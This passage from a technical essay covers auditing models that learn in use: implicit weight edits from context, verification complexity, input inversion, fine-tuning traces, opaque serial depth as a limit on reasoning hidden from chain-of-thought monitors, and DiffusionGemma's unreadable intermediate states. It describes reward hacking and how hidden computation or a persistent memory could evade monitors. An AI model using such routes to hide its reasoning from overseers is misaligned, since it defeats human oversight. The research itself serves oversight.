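Real transformer blocks also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) prove a version of the result for such blocks that covers every token position and every layer. In this version, the context acts as a rank-one change to W plus a change to a bias, a vector that the block adds at the end. Dherin and colleagues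 found that, in a ten-layer transformer, the real computation and the one with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. Both groups ran their tests on linear regression, and Innocenti and Achour name language models as the next step. The algebra does not depend on what a model was trained on, so tests on language models would mainly check for rounding error.

Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the model never computes it. The identity also holds for a network with random weights reading a meaningless prompt, so it isn't evidence that a model learns anything. They also rewrite the token-by-token sequence of changes as a form of gradient descent, but acknowledge that any sequence of additions can be written that way.

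The identity shows that comparing weights can miss a change that acts like a weight edit. Researchers can change a fact in a language model by making a rank-one edit to one of its weight matrices, and an auditor could detect that edit by comparing the weights with a reference copy. For any given token, a context can change a block's output just as a rank-one edit would, but the auditor would find no difference because the stored weights stay the same. However, the identity does not guarantee a matching context for every weight change, so it does not show that input alone could make a model do whatever retraining could.

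### Reading the learning method from the weights

An audit of the slow weights would be worth more if it revealed how the model learns from its context, even without showing what a particular copy has learned. In small linear models it can. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built by hand the linear attention layer described earlier, which learns a regression rule by gradient descent. Each token holds an input x and its target y side by side. For N examples and an initial guess W₀ at the rule, a gradient step of size η on the average squared error changes the guess by

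ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

The layer's key and query matrices copy x and discard y. Its value matrix computes W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, the error of the initial guess on example i, and its output matrix multiplies the result by η/N. For a new input x, the layer therefore sums (η/N)(W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x) over the examples, which equals −ΔW x. Adding this to −W₀x, the starting value in the place for the missing target, gives −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives the prediction after one step of learning.

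The earlier example, in which such a layer learned to double its input, is the case where W₀ is zero.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples, without specifying a learning method. The trained weights matched the hand-built ones, apart from rescalings that cancel out, and the layer had the same error as one gradient step. Anyone who read those weights could have identified the learning method before giving the network a new task. Weight-level analysis succeeded here, but they expected this result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in larger transformers.

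Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue against extending the result to language models. They separate two claims that are easy to run together: that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, which the construction proves, and that ordinary training on text produces such weights. Their evidence against the latter comes mostly from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters:

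- **Sparsity.** At LLaMA's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.
- **Number of examples.** The constructed output matrix contains η/N, so the slow weights would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt.
- **Order.** Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Reordering eight examples in LLaMA's prompt changed its predictions, and by more than reordering them changed the results of training methods that take examples one at a time.
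- **Outputs.** Shen and colleagues put examples in the prompt of one copy and fine-tuned another copy on the same examples, meaning that they trained it further. The two copies' ten most probable next tokens overlapped less than those of two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

The last comparison is weaker than it looks, since most pairs of fine-tuned copies also overlapped little with each other, and fine-tuning on so few examples may be erratic. Shen and colleagues also could not test every subset of the weights that might hold an internal learner, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis. The evidence on order is more damaging to the equivalence because it counts against any order-independent method, wherever in the network it might run.

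*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of learning under tighter control, in 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The models had to learn an artificial language, a set of strings generated by fixed grammar rules, from up to 1,024 samples. A model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning usually worked better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on related languages. The probabilities that the two methods gave to individual strings were similar while a model had only partly learned the language, but diverged as it improved. In-context learning also depended much more than fine-tuning did on the model and on which tokens served as the language's alphabet.

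An auditor who cannot see a copy's state therefore has no easy substitute for it. The auditor could fine-tune a fresh copy on the client's documents and study its weights, but this would show what the model learns when trained on those documents. The deployed copy only read them and may have learned something else.

### What the slow weights do determine

There is still a serious case for auditing the weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of research on how networks compute, describes networks as learning parameters that implement algorithms, which then transform the activations. If so, the slow weights and the model's code are the whole program, and the state is only its data. The weights and code fix the rule by which each input changes the state, the size of the memory, and the state in which a new copy starts. Anyone who also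 has a complete log of the inputs can compute the present state exactly, rounding errors aside.

The state can affect the output only through the slow weights. If an auditor could prove from the weights that no reachable state leads to a certain output, the proof would cover everything that any copy could learn in use, and the auditor would not have to inspect any running copies.

These points are all correct, but an auditor can learn less from most of them than it seems. For instance, the update rule of a Gated DeltaNet layer is the same whether the client writes "Turin" or "Lyon", so an auditor can't tell from the rule which one the client wrote. Knowing how the memory stores a vector also doesn't explain how the whole model learns from a text. Researchers still dispute how language models do this, even though the weights are open to inspection.

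The size of the memory limits how much a copy of the model can have learned, but it doesn't determine what the copy has learned. For example, a single bit is enough to record which of two people the model should obey.

The starting state is the easiest of these to establish. It is typically zero, as Irie and Gershman note, or stored in the parameter file. But the operator may have loaded a saved state instead, so an auditor has to examine the software that launched a particular copy to know how it started.

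### Which states a copy could reach

An audit cannot test every state that a copy of the model can reach. The 36-layer example in the previous section has 18,874,368 fast weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 301,989,888 bits, which allow about 2^302,000,000 configurations. A copy reaches only the configurations that some input produces. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2^16,610 texts of 1,000 tokens, so these texts can lead to only a minute fraction of the configurations, and many of the resulting states will produce similar behavior. But 2^16,610 is still far too many to test one by one, and a copy in long use reads much more than 1,000 tokens.

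A proof may still be possible when there are too many inputs to check one by one, because mathematicians routinely prove statements about infinitely many cases. Whether a general method could find such proofs is a question of computational complexity, which Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* for recurrent models whose state follows a linear rule. They ask whether, given the complete model, any input sequence makes it accept, meaning output 1. In an audit, "accept" could stand for any forbidden output.

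Alsmann and Lange prove that no algorithm can decide, for every state-space model, whether the model accepts any text at all, if its numbers can have unlimited precision. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple computers with two counters that can run any program. For each machine, they build a state-space model that accepts exactly the texts that record a run of the machine from start to halt. A general test for whether a model accepts any text would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is known to be impossible. The result still holds if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

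Real models use numbers with a fixed number of bits, so it is possible in principle to determine whether any input triggers the forbidden output. For models that scale each entry of the state separately, depending on the input, this problem is then PSPACE-complete. It is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and all known methods can take exponential time. If an input that triggers the forbidden output exists, the shortest one may be exponentially long. Limiting the input's length makes the problem easier, but it is still NP-complete when the permitted length counts towards the problem's size.

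These worst-case results mean that no method is likely to work efficiently on every model. A particular model may still be easy to verify, especially if its designers built it to be. So an auditor can sometimes obtain a proof from the weights that covers all future learning, but cannot count on getting one for a given model.

### Recomputing the state from a log

Checking what the model does with one known input is far easier. Alsmann and Lange note that it takes only polynomial time, since it only requires running the model. An auditor who has the slow weights, the starting state and the full input can use the equation for sₜ to compute every later state in turn. A personal assistant that reads 30,000 tokens a day reads about 11 million a year, which is manageable to replay. A shared system that carries one state across many users could accumulate far more tokens.

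The log has to contain everything that entered the model, in order. That includes hidden instructions from the operator, retrieved documents, results from other software, and the model's own words, which become part of its input. If the operator replaced the slow weights during that time, the auditor also needs the earlier versions and the times of the changes. Even one missing entry can make the rebuilt memory wrong. In the earlier worked example, the value under a key changed from 3 to 7, and a memory rebuilt from a log without that change would still return 3.

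Replaying even a complete log may not reproduce the state exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which varies between chips and with how the software groups its work. If the log records the words the model produced, these rounding errors cannot change the conversation during replay, but they can still build up in the state.

Privacy is often the harder obstacle. A client may refuse to show an auditor its correspondence, or the operator may have promised to delete it after 30 days. Deleting the text does not remove its effect on a saved state, so the copy can keep using what it learned from documents that no longer exist.

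Replaying a full log, where one exists, shows how the copy reached its present state and lets testers question a duplicate in that state without disturbing the original. But replay uses the inputs and the state as well as the weights, so this is no longer a weight-level audit. A person can read the log directly, but not the array of numbers that replay produces, and the log does not show which parts of it the model kept.

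### From the state back to its history

If the log is missing, an auditor with access to the state might try to reconstruct the input text from it. For transformers, this is possible to a surprising degree. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model, different texts produce different internal vectors at the last token, with probability one over the random weights from which training starts.

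In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the vectors for two texts as a function of the weights. Because every part of the network is a very smooth function, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. They rule out the first case by describing one choice of weights that gives the two texts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore fall outside this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. They also compared billions of pairs of texts in six language models and found no two texts with the same vector.

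Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from one layer's vectors at all positions. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token until the resulting vector matches the recorded one, then fixes that token and moves on to the second. This works because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the text. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the method could be applied to a leaked key-value cache, for example.

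Recovering a text from the last vector alone is much harder, and they leave an efficient method for it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies recovery from the vectors at all positions, also treats the difficulty as computational, since the theorem guarantees a single right answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to the model's output probabilities, but notes that real parameters and activations have finite precision.

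Finite precision matters more for longer texts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 4,000 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last vector, though such pairs may be almost impossible to find. A full set of vectors, one per position, avoids this limit because each vector only has to identify the next token.

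A fixed-size memory can distinguish only a limited number of texts. The fast-weight memory with 302 million bits cannot distinguish all texts of 18.2 million tokens, because there are more such texts than memory configurations. In practice, decay and interference will make it fail at much shorter lengths. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies to transformers but not to fixed-size memories. An auditor can therefore recover the history of a model with a full cache from its state, but generally needs the log for a purely recurrent model. The slow weights do not contain the history in either case, although SIPIT needs them to compute the vectors it compares.

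### Learning that does leave traces in the weights

When developers train new knowledge into the slow weights, an auditor can detect the change by comparing the weights with a reference copy, and further analysis can sometimes show what the model learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes one such analysis, the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers gave the original and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all samples.

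The researchers then translated the average difference into words that the model associates with it. They also added an enlarged version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which made the text resemble the fine-tuning data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The words recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the enlarged difference added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cat coffee.

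*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and others had learned to give bad advice or keep a word secret. An AI agent that saw words and texts recovered from the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces seem to come from training on very uniform material. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of them, so an auditor should not expect every weight change to be this easy to read.

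The method works only when the auditor has a reference copy whose slow weights differ from those of the model being audited. If an auditor applied it to the two copies from the start of this section and gave each an empty state, every difference would be zero apart from rounding. The auditor could instead compare a copy loaded with Friday's saved state to one with an empty state. That might reveal what the model had learned since Monday, but it requires access to the saved state.

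Test-time training makes it especially easy to inspect the wrong copy of the weights. In TTT-E2E, for example, some layers change during use, but the parameter file stores only their starting values, so its checksum will still match the approved one while the system runs. An auditor who copied those layers from the running program's memory would find different values and could compare them with the file, as one compares a fine-tuned model with its original.

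## Architectural bounds on computation that never appears as text

An overseer can sometimes monitor a language model without reading its weights or state. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check this chain of thought. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note that some misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, often shows only in the chain of thought. In reward hacking, a model exploits the test of its work instead of doing the work. They also cite evidence that monitors do much better with the chain of thought than without it.

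The transformer architecture gives a reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text. Each layer reads the output of the layer below and the cache entries that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Information can therefore move up through the layers or forward along the text, but it can return from a late layer to an early one only through an output token, which enters at the first layer like any other input. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers provide must pass through written tokens. A memory that carries numbers from late layers back to early ones would remove this constraint, and the model could then work through a long plan without writing it down.

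### Measuring the longest hidden computation

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat all the computation a model does in response to a prompt as one circuit of gates, each performing a simple operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates on separate paths can work at the same time, so depth counts only the steps that must happen in sequence. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding n numbers takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

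Some points in the circuit hold something a person can interpret, such as a token. For each such point u, let fᵤ be the function that computes u from the nearest interpretable points before it. Then

opaque serial depth = the largest value of depth(fᵤ) over all u

Here depth(f) is the depth of the shallowest circuit among those that compute f with size polynomial in the number of parameters. The size limit rules out a table listing the output for every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes f within the size limit gives an upper bound on depth(f).

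For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer needs a multiplication and an activation function (2 steps). The second needs a multiplication, two levels of addition and an activation function (4 steps), and the output needs a multiplication and two levels of addition (3 steps).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for the Gemma 3 language models at their maximum text lengths: 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Text length, T, has little effect on these bounds. For the smallest model the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, so doubling the text length adds only 8.

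They also worked out how the depth grows in other designs. In the table below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the activations and C the number of hidden reasoning steps. O(…) means "grows at most in proportion to".

| Design | Longest path without a readable step | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | One pass through the layers | O(L(log T + log D)) |
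| Text diffusion model with readable intermediate tokens | One round of refinement | Same as one pass |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along all the tokens | O((L + T) log D) |
| Model that feeds its hidden state back in as its next "thought" | One pass for every hidden reasoning step | O(LC(log T + log D)) |
| Model with a persistent, unreadable memory | As long as the memory's history | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

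The last design has no such bound. The model can read an item from memory, process it further and write it back, so the computation behind a single stored item can grow for as long as the system is in use.

### A fixed rule for what counts as interpretable

These results depend heavily on which points count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to whoever uses the measure. They suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, and whether training pushed its content towards human-written text. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set requirements on how developers build and train the model instead. A step counts as interpretable only if it meets all of these:

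- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that step, such as text, code or images.
- The developers have not added outputs that had no meaning in pre-training, such as continuous vectors or invented tokens.
- They have not altered the model to use its tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its own activations.
- They have not trained the model by sending gradients back through the step, as they would through an ordinary activation.

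Sheffield and colleagues' rule is stricter than Brown-Cohen and colleagues' in some cases, such as when a model passes on a weighted mixture of several candidate tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would call the mixture interpretable because it consists of ordinary tokens, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because pre-training did not include such mixtures. Their rule is lenient in another respect, since a chain of thought still counts as interpretable if ordinary reinforcement learning has made it unintelligible. They accept this so that a company can work out a model's depth before training it. Redwood Research, where they did this work, wants companies to publish how they would identify architectures that weaken monitoring, with opaque serial depth as the baseline, and what test results would convince them that a suspect architecture does no harm.

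Sheffield and colleagues allow any gate that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from sums, since each layer repeatedly adds up about d numbers and its attention adds up S. The 17 includes 7 for attention heads with 128 entries and 2 because the feed-forward network is usually four times as wide as the rest of the layer.

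For a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens of text, the base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 12 and 17. Each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 to the depth, for a total of 60 × 82 = 4,920. Doubling the text would add 60, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. Writing out a long chain of thought does not multiply the depth, because the count restarts at every token. If the same model instead fed its hidden state back in for 1,000 steps, the depth would be about 4.9 million.

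In a detailed count, Sheffield and colleagues found a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. The newer count is lower because it uses more powerful gates and a more economical circuit, so depths are comparable only when counted under the same rules. Under the newer rules, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would raise the depth by about 22% a year.

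### Why a linear recurrence adds little depth

The table's bound for recurrent networks counts at least one step per token. Ignoring constant factors, the dimensions above give (60 + 131,072) × 12, or about 1.6 million. Sheffield and colleagues find only a moderate increase for Mamba and for DeltaNet, a model built on the delta rule, even though both carry an unreadable state from token to token. Their states follow a linear rule, so a much shallower circuit can compute them than one that processes the tokens in order.

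Rearranging the delta rule gives

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁Mₜ + bₜ

with Mₜ = I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ and bₜ = βₜvₜkₜᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Substituting one step into the next gives

W₂ = W₀(M₁M₂) + (b₁M₂ + b₂)

which has the same form as a single step. With plain numbers, halving and adding 1, then halving and adding 3, is the same as dividing by 4 and adding 3.5. A circuit can therefore merge steps 1 and 2 while it merges steps 3 and 4, then merge the two results, and so on. Since 131,072 is 2¹⁷, it needs 17 rounds. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) describes this method, called a parallel scan, which works if the inputs are known in advance. For opaque serial depth they are, because the tokens count as interpretable and each hidden computation starts from them.

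Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, prove that any linear recurrent network has equivalent circuits whose depth grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Nonlinear networks can solve problems for which nobody has found circuits this shallow, and most complexity theorists doubt that any exist. Even for nonlinear networks with limited numerical precision, the best known depth grows with the square of the logarithm. At lengths from 64,000 to a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 16 to 20 and its square is about 256 to 400.

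In principle, a circuit could merge the steps of a nonlinear network too, by tabulating what each token does to every possible state. But even a 100-bit state has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the table would exceed the limit of 10²⁶ gates. The bound of one step per token is therefore realistic for a nonlinear network with a large state.

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether trained networks could decide if a chain of links led from one node of a graph to another. After training on graphs of up to 100 nodes, a nonlinear recurrent network stayed almost perfect on graphs of up to 300 nodes, while a transformer, Mamba and DeltaNet all became much less accurate. The task is artificial, but the result matches the theory.

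Mamba adds less depth than DeltaNet because it scales each entry of its state separately, so merging two steps takes about two levels of gates. Merging two DeltaNet steps requires multiplying matrices, which takes about nine levels if the keys have 128 entries. On this rough count, 17 rounds of merging add 34 levels per layer for Mamba and 153 for DeltaNet, compared with 82 for a full layer of the standard transformer above. Sheffield and colleagues find the increase from delta-rule layers somewhat concerning, but less so than an equal increase from stacking more layers.

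### Memory banks and training during use

The increase is much larger when a model stores activations and later feeds them back in as input. With such an opaque memory bank, a result from the last layer can re-enter at the first, pass through every layer again and return to storage. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, the longest chain of such memories then determines the depth. This worries them less than hidden-state feedback at every token because the loop is slower, and they discuss a variant of their definition that would exempt loops with only one step per day or week. Their main definition includes these loops because people could not understand what the model was repeatedly storing and fetching.

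Saving a state to disk does not by itself create such a loop. When software restores a transformer's cache, each layer reads the entries that the same layer stored, so the result is equivalent to one pass over a longer text. Similarly, if a DeltaNet kept its matrices for a year while reading 11 million tokens, the number of merging rounds needed would rise only from 17 to 24.

Test-time training lets late layers affect earlier ones, because a gradient step uses errors at the network's output to change weights further down. In TTT-E2E, Tandon and colleagues take one such step per 1,000 tokens, or about 128 over 128,000 tokens, and each step uses weights that the previous one changed. The gradients reach only the last quarter of the layers, so a path through one update goes up and back down that quarter, covering about half the network's depth. Over 128 updates, the hidden path is therefore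 roughly 64 times as long as one pass through the whole network.

Test-time training causes the large increase when the memory is a nonlinear network, as in TTT-E2E. If the memory is a single matrix, the method can reduce to the delta rule, and the parallel scan applies.

Sheffield and colleagues are reasonably happy to count test-time training as a large increase, but they consider most versions much less worrying than hidden-state feedback and accept that a reasonable definition could treat many of them differently. The simplest version, dynamic evaluation, continues ordinary training on the text as the model reads it. Its weight updates could in principle carry hidden results from the last layer to the first, but training never optimised them for that purpose. One could therefore argue that a model is unlikely to learn to exploit the updates, and count them as interpretable.

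Sheffield and colleagues would not extend this exemption to meta-learned versions such as TTT-E2E. In these, the outer loop sends gradients through the weight updates, which trains the starting weights so that the updates carry whatever helps later predictions. They see no reason why this could not produce something close to hidden-state feedback, although the updates are infrequent. They do not report an experiment in which a model used its weight updates for hidden reasoning.

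Online training between sessions, by contrast, does not count towards opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues treat it as a process the company runs on the model, not as part of the model's own reasoning. An operator could therefore train a copy every night on the day's conversations without raising its depth, although comparing the slow weights before and after would reveal the training.

### Depth is not a measure of stored knowledge

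Sheffield and colleagues care about depth because many behaviours they fear, such as planning an unauthorised deployment, seem to require many successive steps of thought. A shallow model would have to write some of those steps down. But a limit on the length of hidden computation does not limit how much a model stores or what it stores. A transformer can hold gigabytes of numbers that no one reads in its cache without exceeding the depth of a single pass. A DeltaNet needs no extra depth to store the fact that a supplier has moved to Lyon, or an instruction about whom to obey, and it can retrieve either in one pass when a later question needs it.

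The measure also treats input text as interpretable whether or not anyone has kept it. If an operator deletes a client's documents but keeps the state, the measured depth stays the same, although overseers can no longer read the source of what the copy knows. Even when they can read it, an interpretable point is only a snapshot of the computation, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, and does not explain the method that produced it.

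Depth can also overstate the danger. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's levels come from a normalisation procedure that runs twice in each of its 61 layers and adds 100 levels each time. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it could not carry out dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest weighting paths by the amount of computation along them.

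Modest depth also doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist said GPT-6 Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. The cause is unclear, though Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed.

### Reading the hidden states of DiffusionGemma

A long path through hidden states is less of a problem if people can read those states. Engels and colleagues tested this on DiffusionGemma, which drafts a block of tokens at once and refines it over up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the draft tokens and a continuous vector for each position. If people can't read these intermediate states, the bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they can, the bound falls to 23,571,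 or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The higher bound is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

Each vector is an average of the model's token embeddings (the vectors that stand for words), weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. Engels and colleagues kept the probabilities of only the few most probable tokens and spread the rest evenly over all the others. Scores on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks did not change when they kept the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%, so the model did not seem to need whatever else the vectors contained.

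Engels and colleagues then ran the model on 800 user prompts to examine the retained tokens. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% were identical or similar to tokens at the same or a nearby position in the final answer, even in the earliest rounds. With the top eight, many were unrelated to the answer, especially in later rounds. The unrelated tokens were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

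In tests, a monitor inferred facts about a model's reasoning from its output about equally well for DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. However, most of these outputs spanned many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. Hidden reasoning within a single block could be harder to detect.

Engels and colleagues asked a model for a Fibonacci-like sequence in which the word "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 in an early round, used it to compute the following numbers and only then replaced it. The 3 was necessary for the right answer but appeared only in the intermediate drafts, so a monitor that read only the final output would have missed it.

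Sheffield and colleagues still give DiffusionGemma a high depth, because their rule depends on how training formed a state, not on whether researchers can decode it. They think decoding is worthwhile, but they doubt it can fully replace a written chain of thought and expect it to work less well on larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may depend on DiffusionGemma's design and training. The model's vectors are built as mixtures of word embeddings, which makes them unusually easy to translate into words. The matrix in a DeltaNet layer has no such built-in link to the vocabulary.

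## Experiments with meta-trained learners

When a recurrent state has no built-in link to words, researchers need another way to check their interpretation of it. Small meta-trained networks provide one because the experimenters choose the tasks. They therefore often know what an ideal learner would do and need to remember at each step, and can compare the network's state with that.

### Learning with frozen weights

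Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used one reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network to act as a second such algorithm. In each trial, the network played several episodes in the same randomly drawn environment. At every step it received its latest observation, action and reward, plus a flag marking the end of an episode. The network kept its recurrent state from one episode to the next but started each trial with that state cleared. Training maximised the reward over a whole trial, so the network gained by exploring early and using what it found later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this objective encourages exploration implicitly.

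Some of the environments were multi-armed bandits. A bandit is a row of levers, called arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability, or 0 otherwise. The player has to divide a limited number of pulls between finding out which arm is best and pulling that arm. The table shows the average total reward in three of the nine settings.

| Setting | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
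|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

Humans designed the three methods in the middle columns. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current probability estimates and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for an endless game in which later rewards count for less, so a network trained for a short game can slightly outperform it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did clearly worse than the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate a Gittins player, and it performed as well as the original. The architecture could therefore implement the better algorithm, but reinforcement learning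 had not found it.

The pattern was similar in random environments with ten states and five actions, where an action also affects what the player can do next. Over 10 episodes, RL² earned a reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed method. Over 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7, compared with 1,973.9 for the best hand-designed method.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* gives clear evidence that a network can store what it learns in its recurrent state. The researchers trained networks on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, then froze the weights and tested the networks on 300 new bandits. The best networks did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, but not as well as the Gittins index. At each pull, the input contained only the previous action, the previous reward and the number of the pull. A player with no memory could repeat an arm that had just given a reward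 and switch otherwise, but it would win only about 59 times in 100 pulls on average, compared with 67 for always pulling the better arm. To do much better, the networks had to use earlier results, and with the weights frozen, only the recurrent state could carry those results forward. When the researchers removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

One experiment in the paper does not depend on memory. In this game, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so 0.2 meant the second arm. With five pulls, a player who tries the ten ordinary arms in turn until the best one appears earns 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm once and the best arm four times earns 20.55. The trained network did this, so it had learned to accept a smaller immediate reward in exchange for information.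 But the previous action and reward are enough to choose every pull after the first, so the result is little evidence about the network's state.

Other experiments did need memory. In one, the arms' payoffs changed within each episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the network's choices and found that it gave more weight to recent rewards when payoffs changed quickly. The network was thus adjusting its own learning rate, even though its weights were fixed. In another task, the network chose between two unfamiliar photographs, one of which always brought a reward. Successful networks chose the right photograph on every trial after the first. Only 43% of training runs reached this level with the better of two designs, and 26% with the other.

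The researchers trained the network on a two-stage decision task with an algorithm that does not build a model of its environment. The network's choices still followed the pattern that neuroscientists usually attribute to planning with such a model, although the researchers caution that this pattern has other possible explanations.

### What an ideal bandit player remembers

Suppose that an arm's chance of paying, p, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that a player has pulled the arm five times and won four. The likelihood of this record is proportional to p⁴(1 − p). The ideal estimate is the average of p weighted by that likelihood:

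∫p⁵(1 − p)dp / ∫p⁴(1 − p)dp = (1/42) / (1/30) = 5/7

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, the estimate is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which gives 1/2 for an arm the player has never tried. If one pull is left, the player should choose the arm with the estimate of 5/7. If many pulls are left, the untried arm may be worth a pull, because it could pay out nine times in ten.

The ideal player needs only the number of wins and losses for each arm, not their order. Over 20 pulls of two arms, there are 4²⁰ possible histories, or about 1.1 trillion, because each pull has two possible arms and two possible results, but there are only 1,771 possible sets of counts. These counts are a minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest summary that keeps all the information useful for the task.

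### Translating a network's state into ideal beliefs

A network could make the same choices as the ideal player by keeping these counts, by keeping the whole history, or in some other way. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tried to find out which. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with accurate beliefs about the range of possible tasks, updates them by the rules of probability, and acts to maximize expected reward.

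The experiments used 14 tasks, each with 20 steps and a known ideal solution. In ten tasks, the networks made predictions, such as the chance that a biased coin would next land heads. The other four were two-armed bandits. The networks' states had 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, whereas the ideal learner needed between two and four.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal learners, even when episodes ran for 30 steps instead of the 20 used in training. Networks that had no recurrent state and received only a short window of recent steps did much worse.

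To compare the states themselves, Mikulik and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the network and the ideal learner the same inputs and recorded both states at every step.
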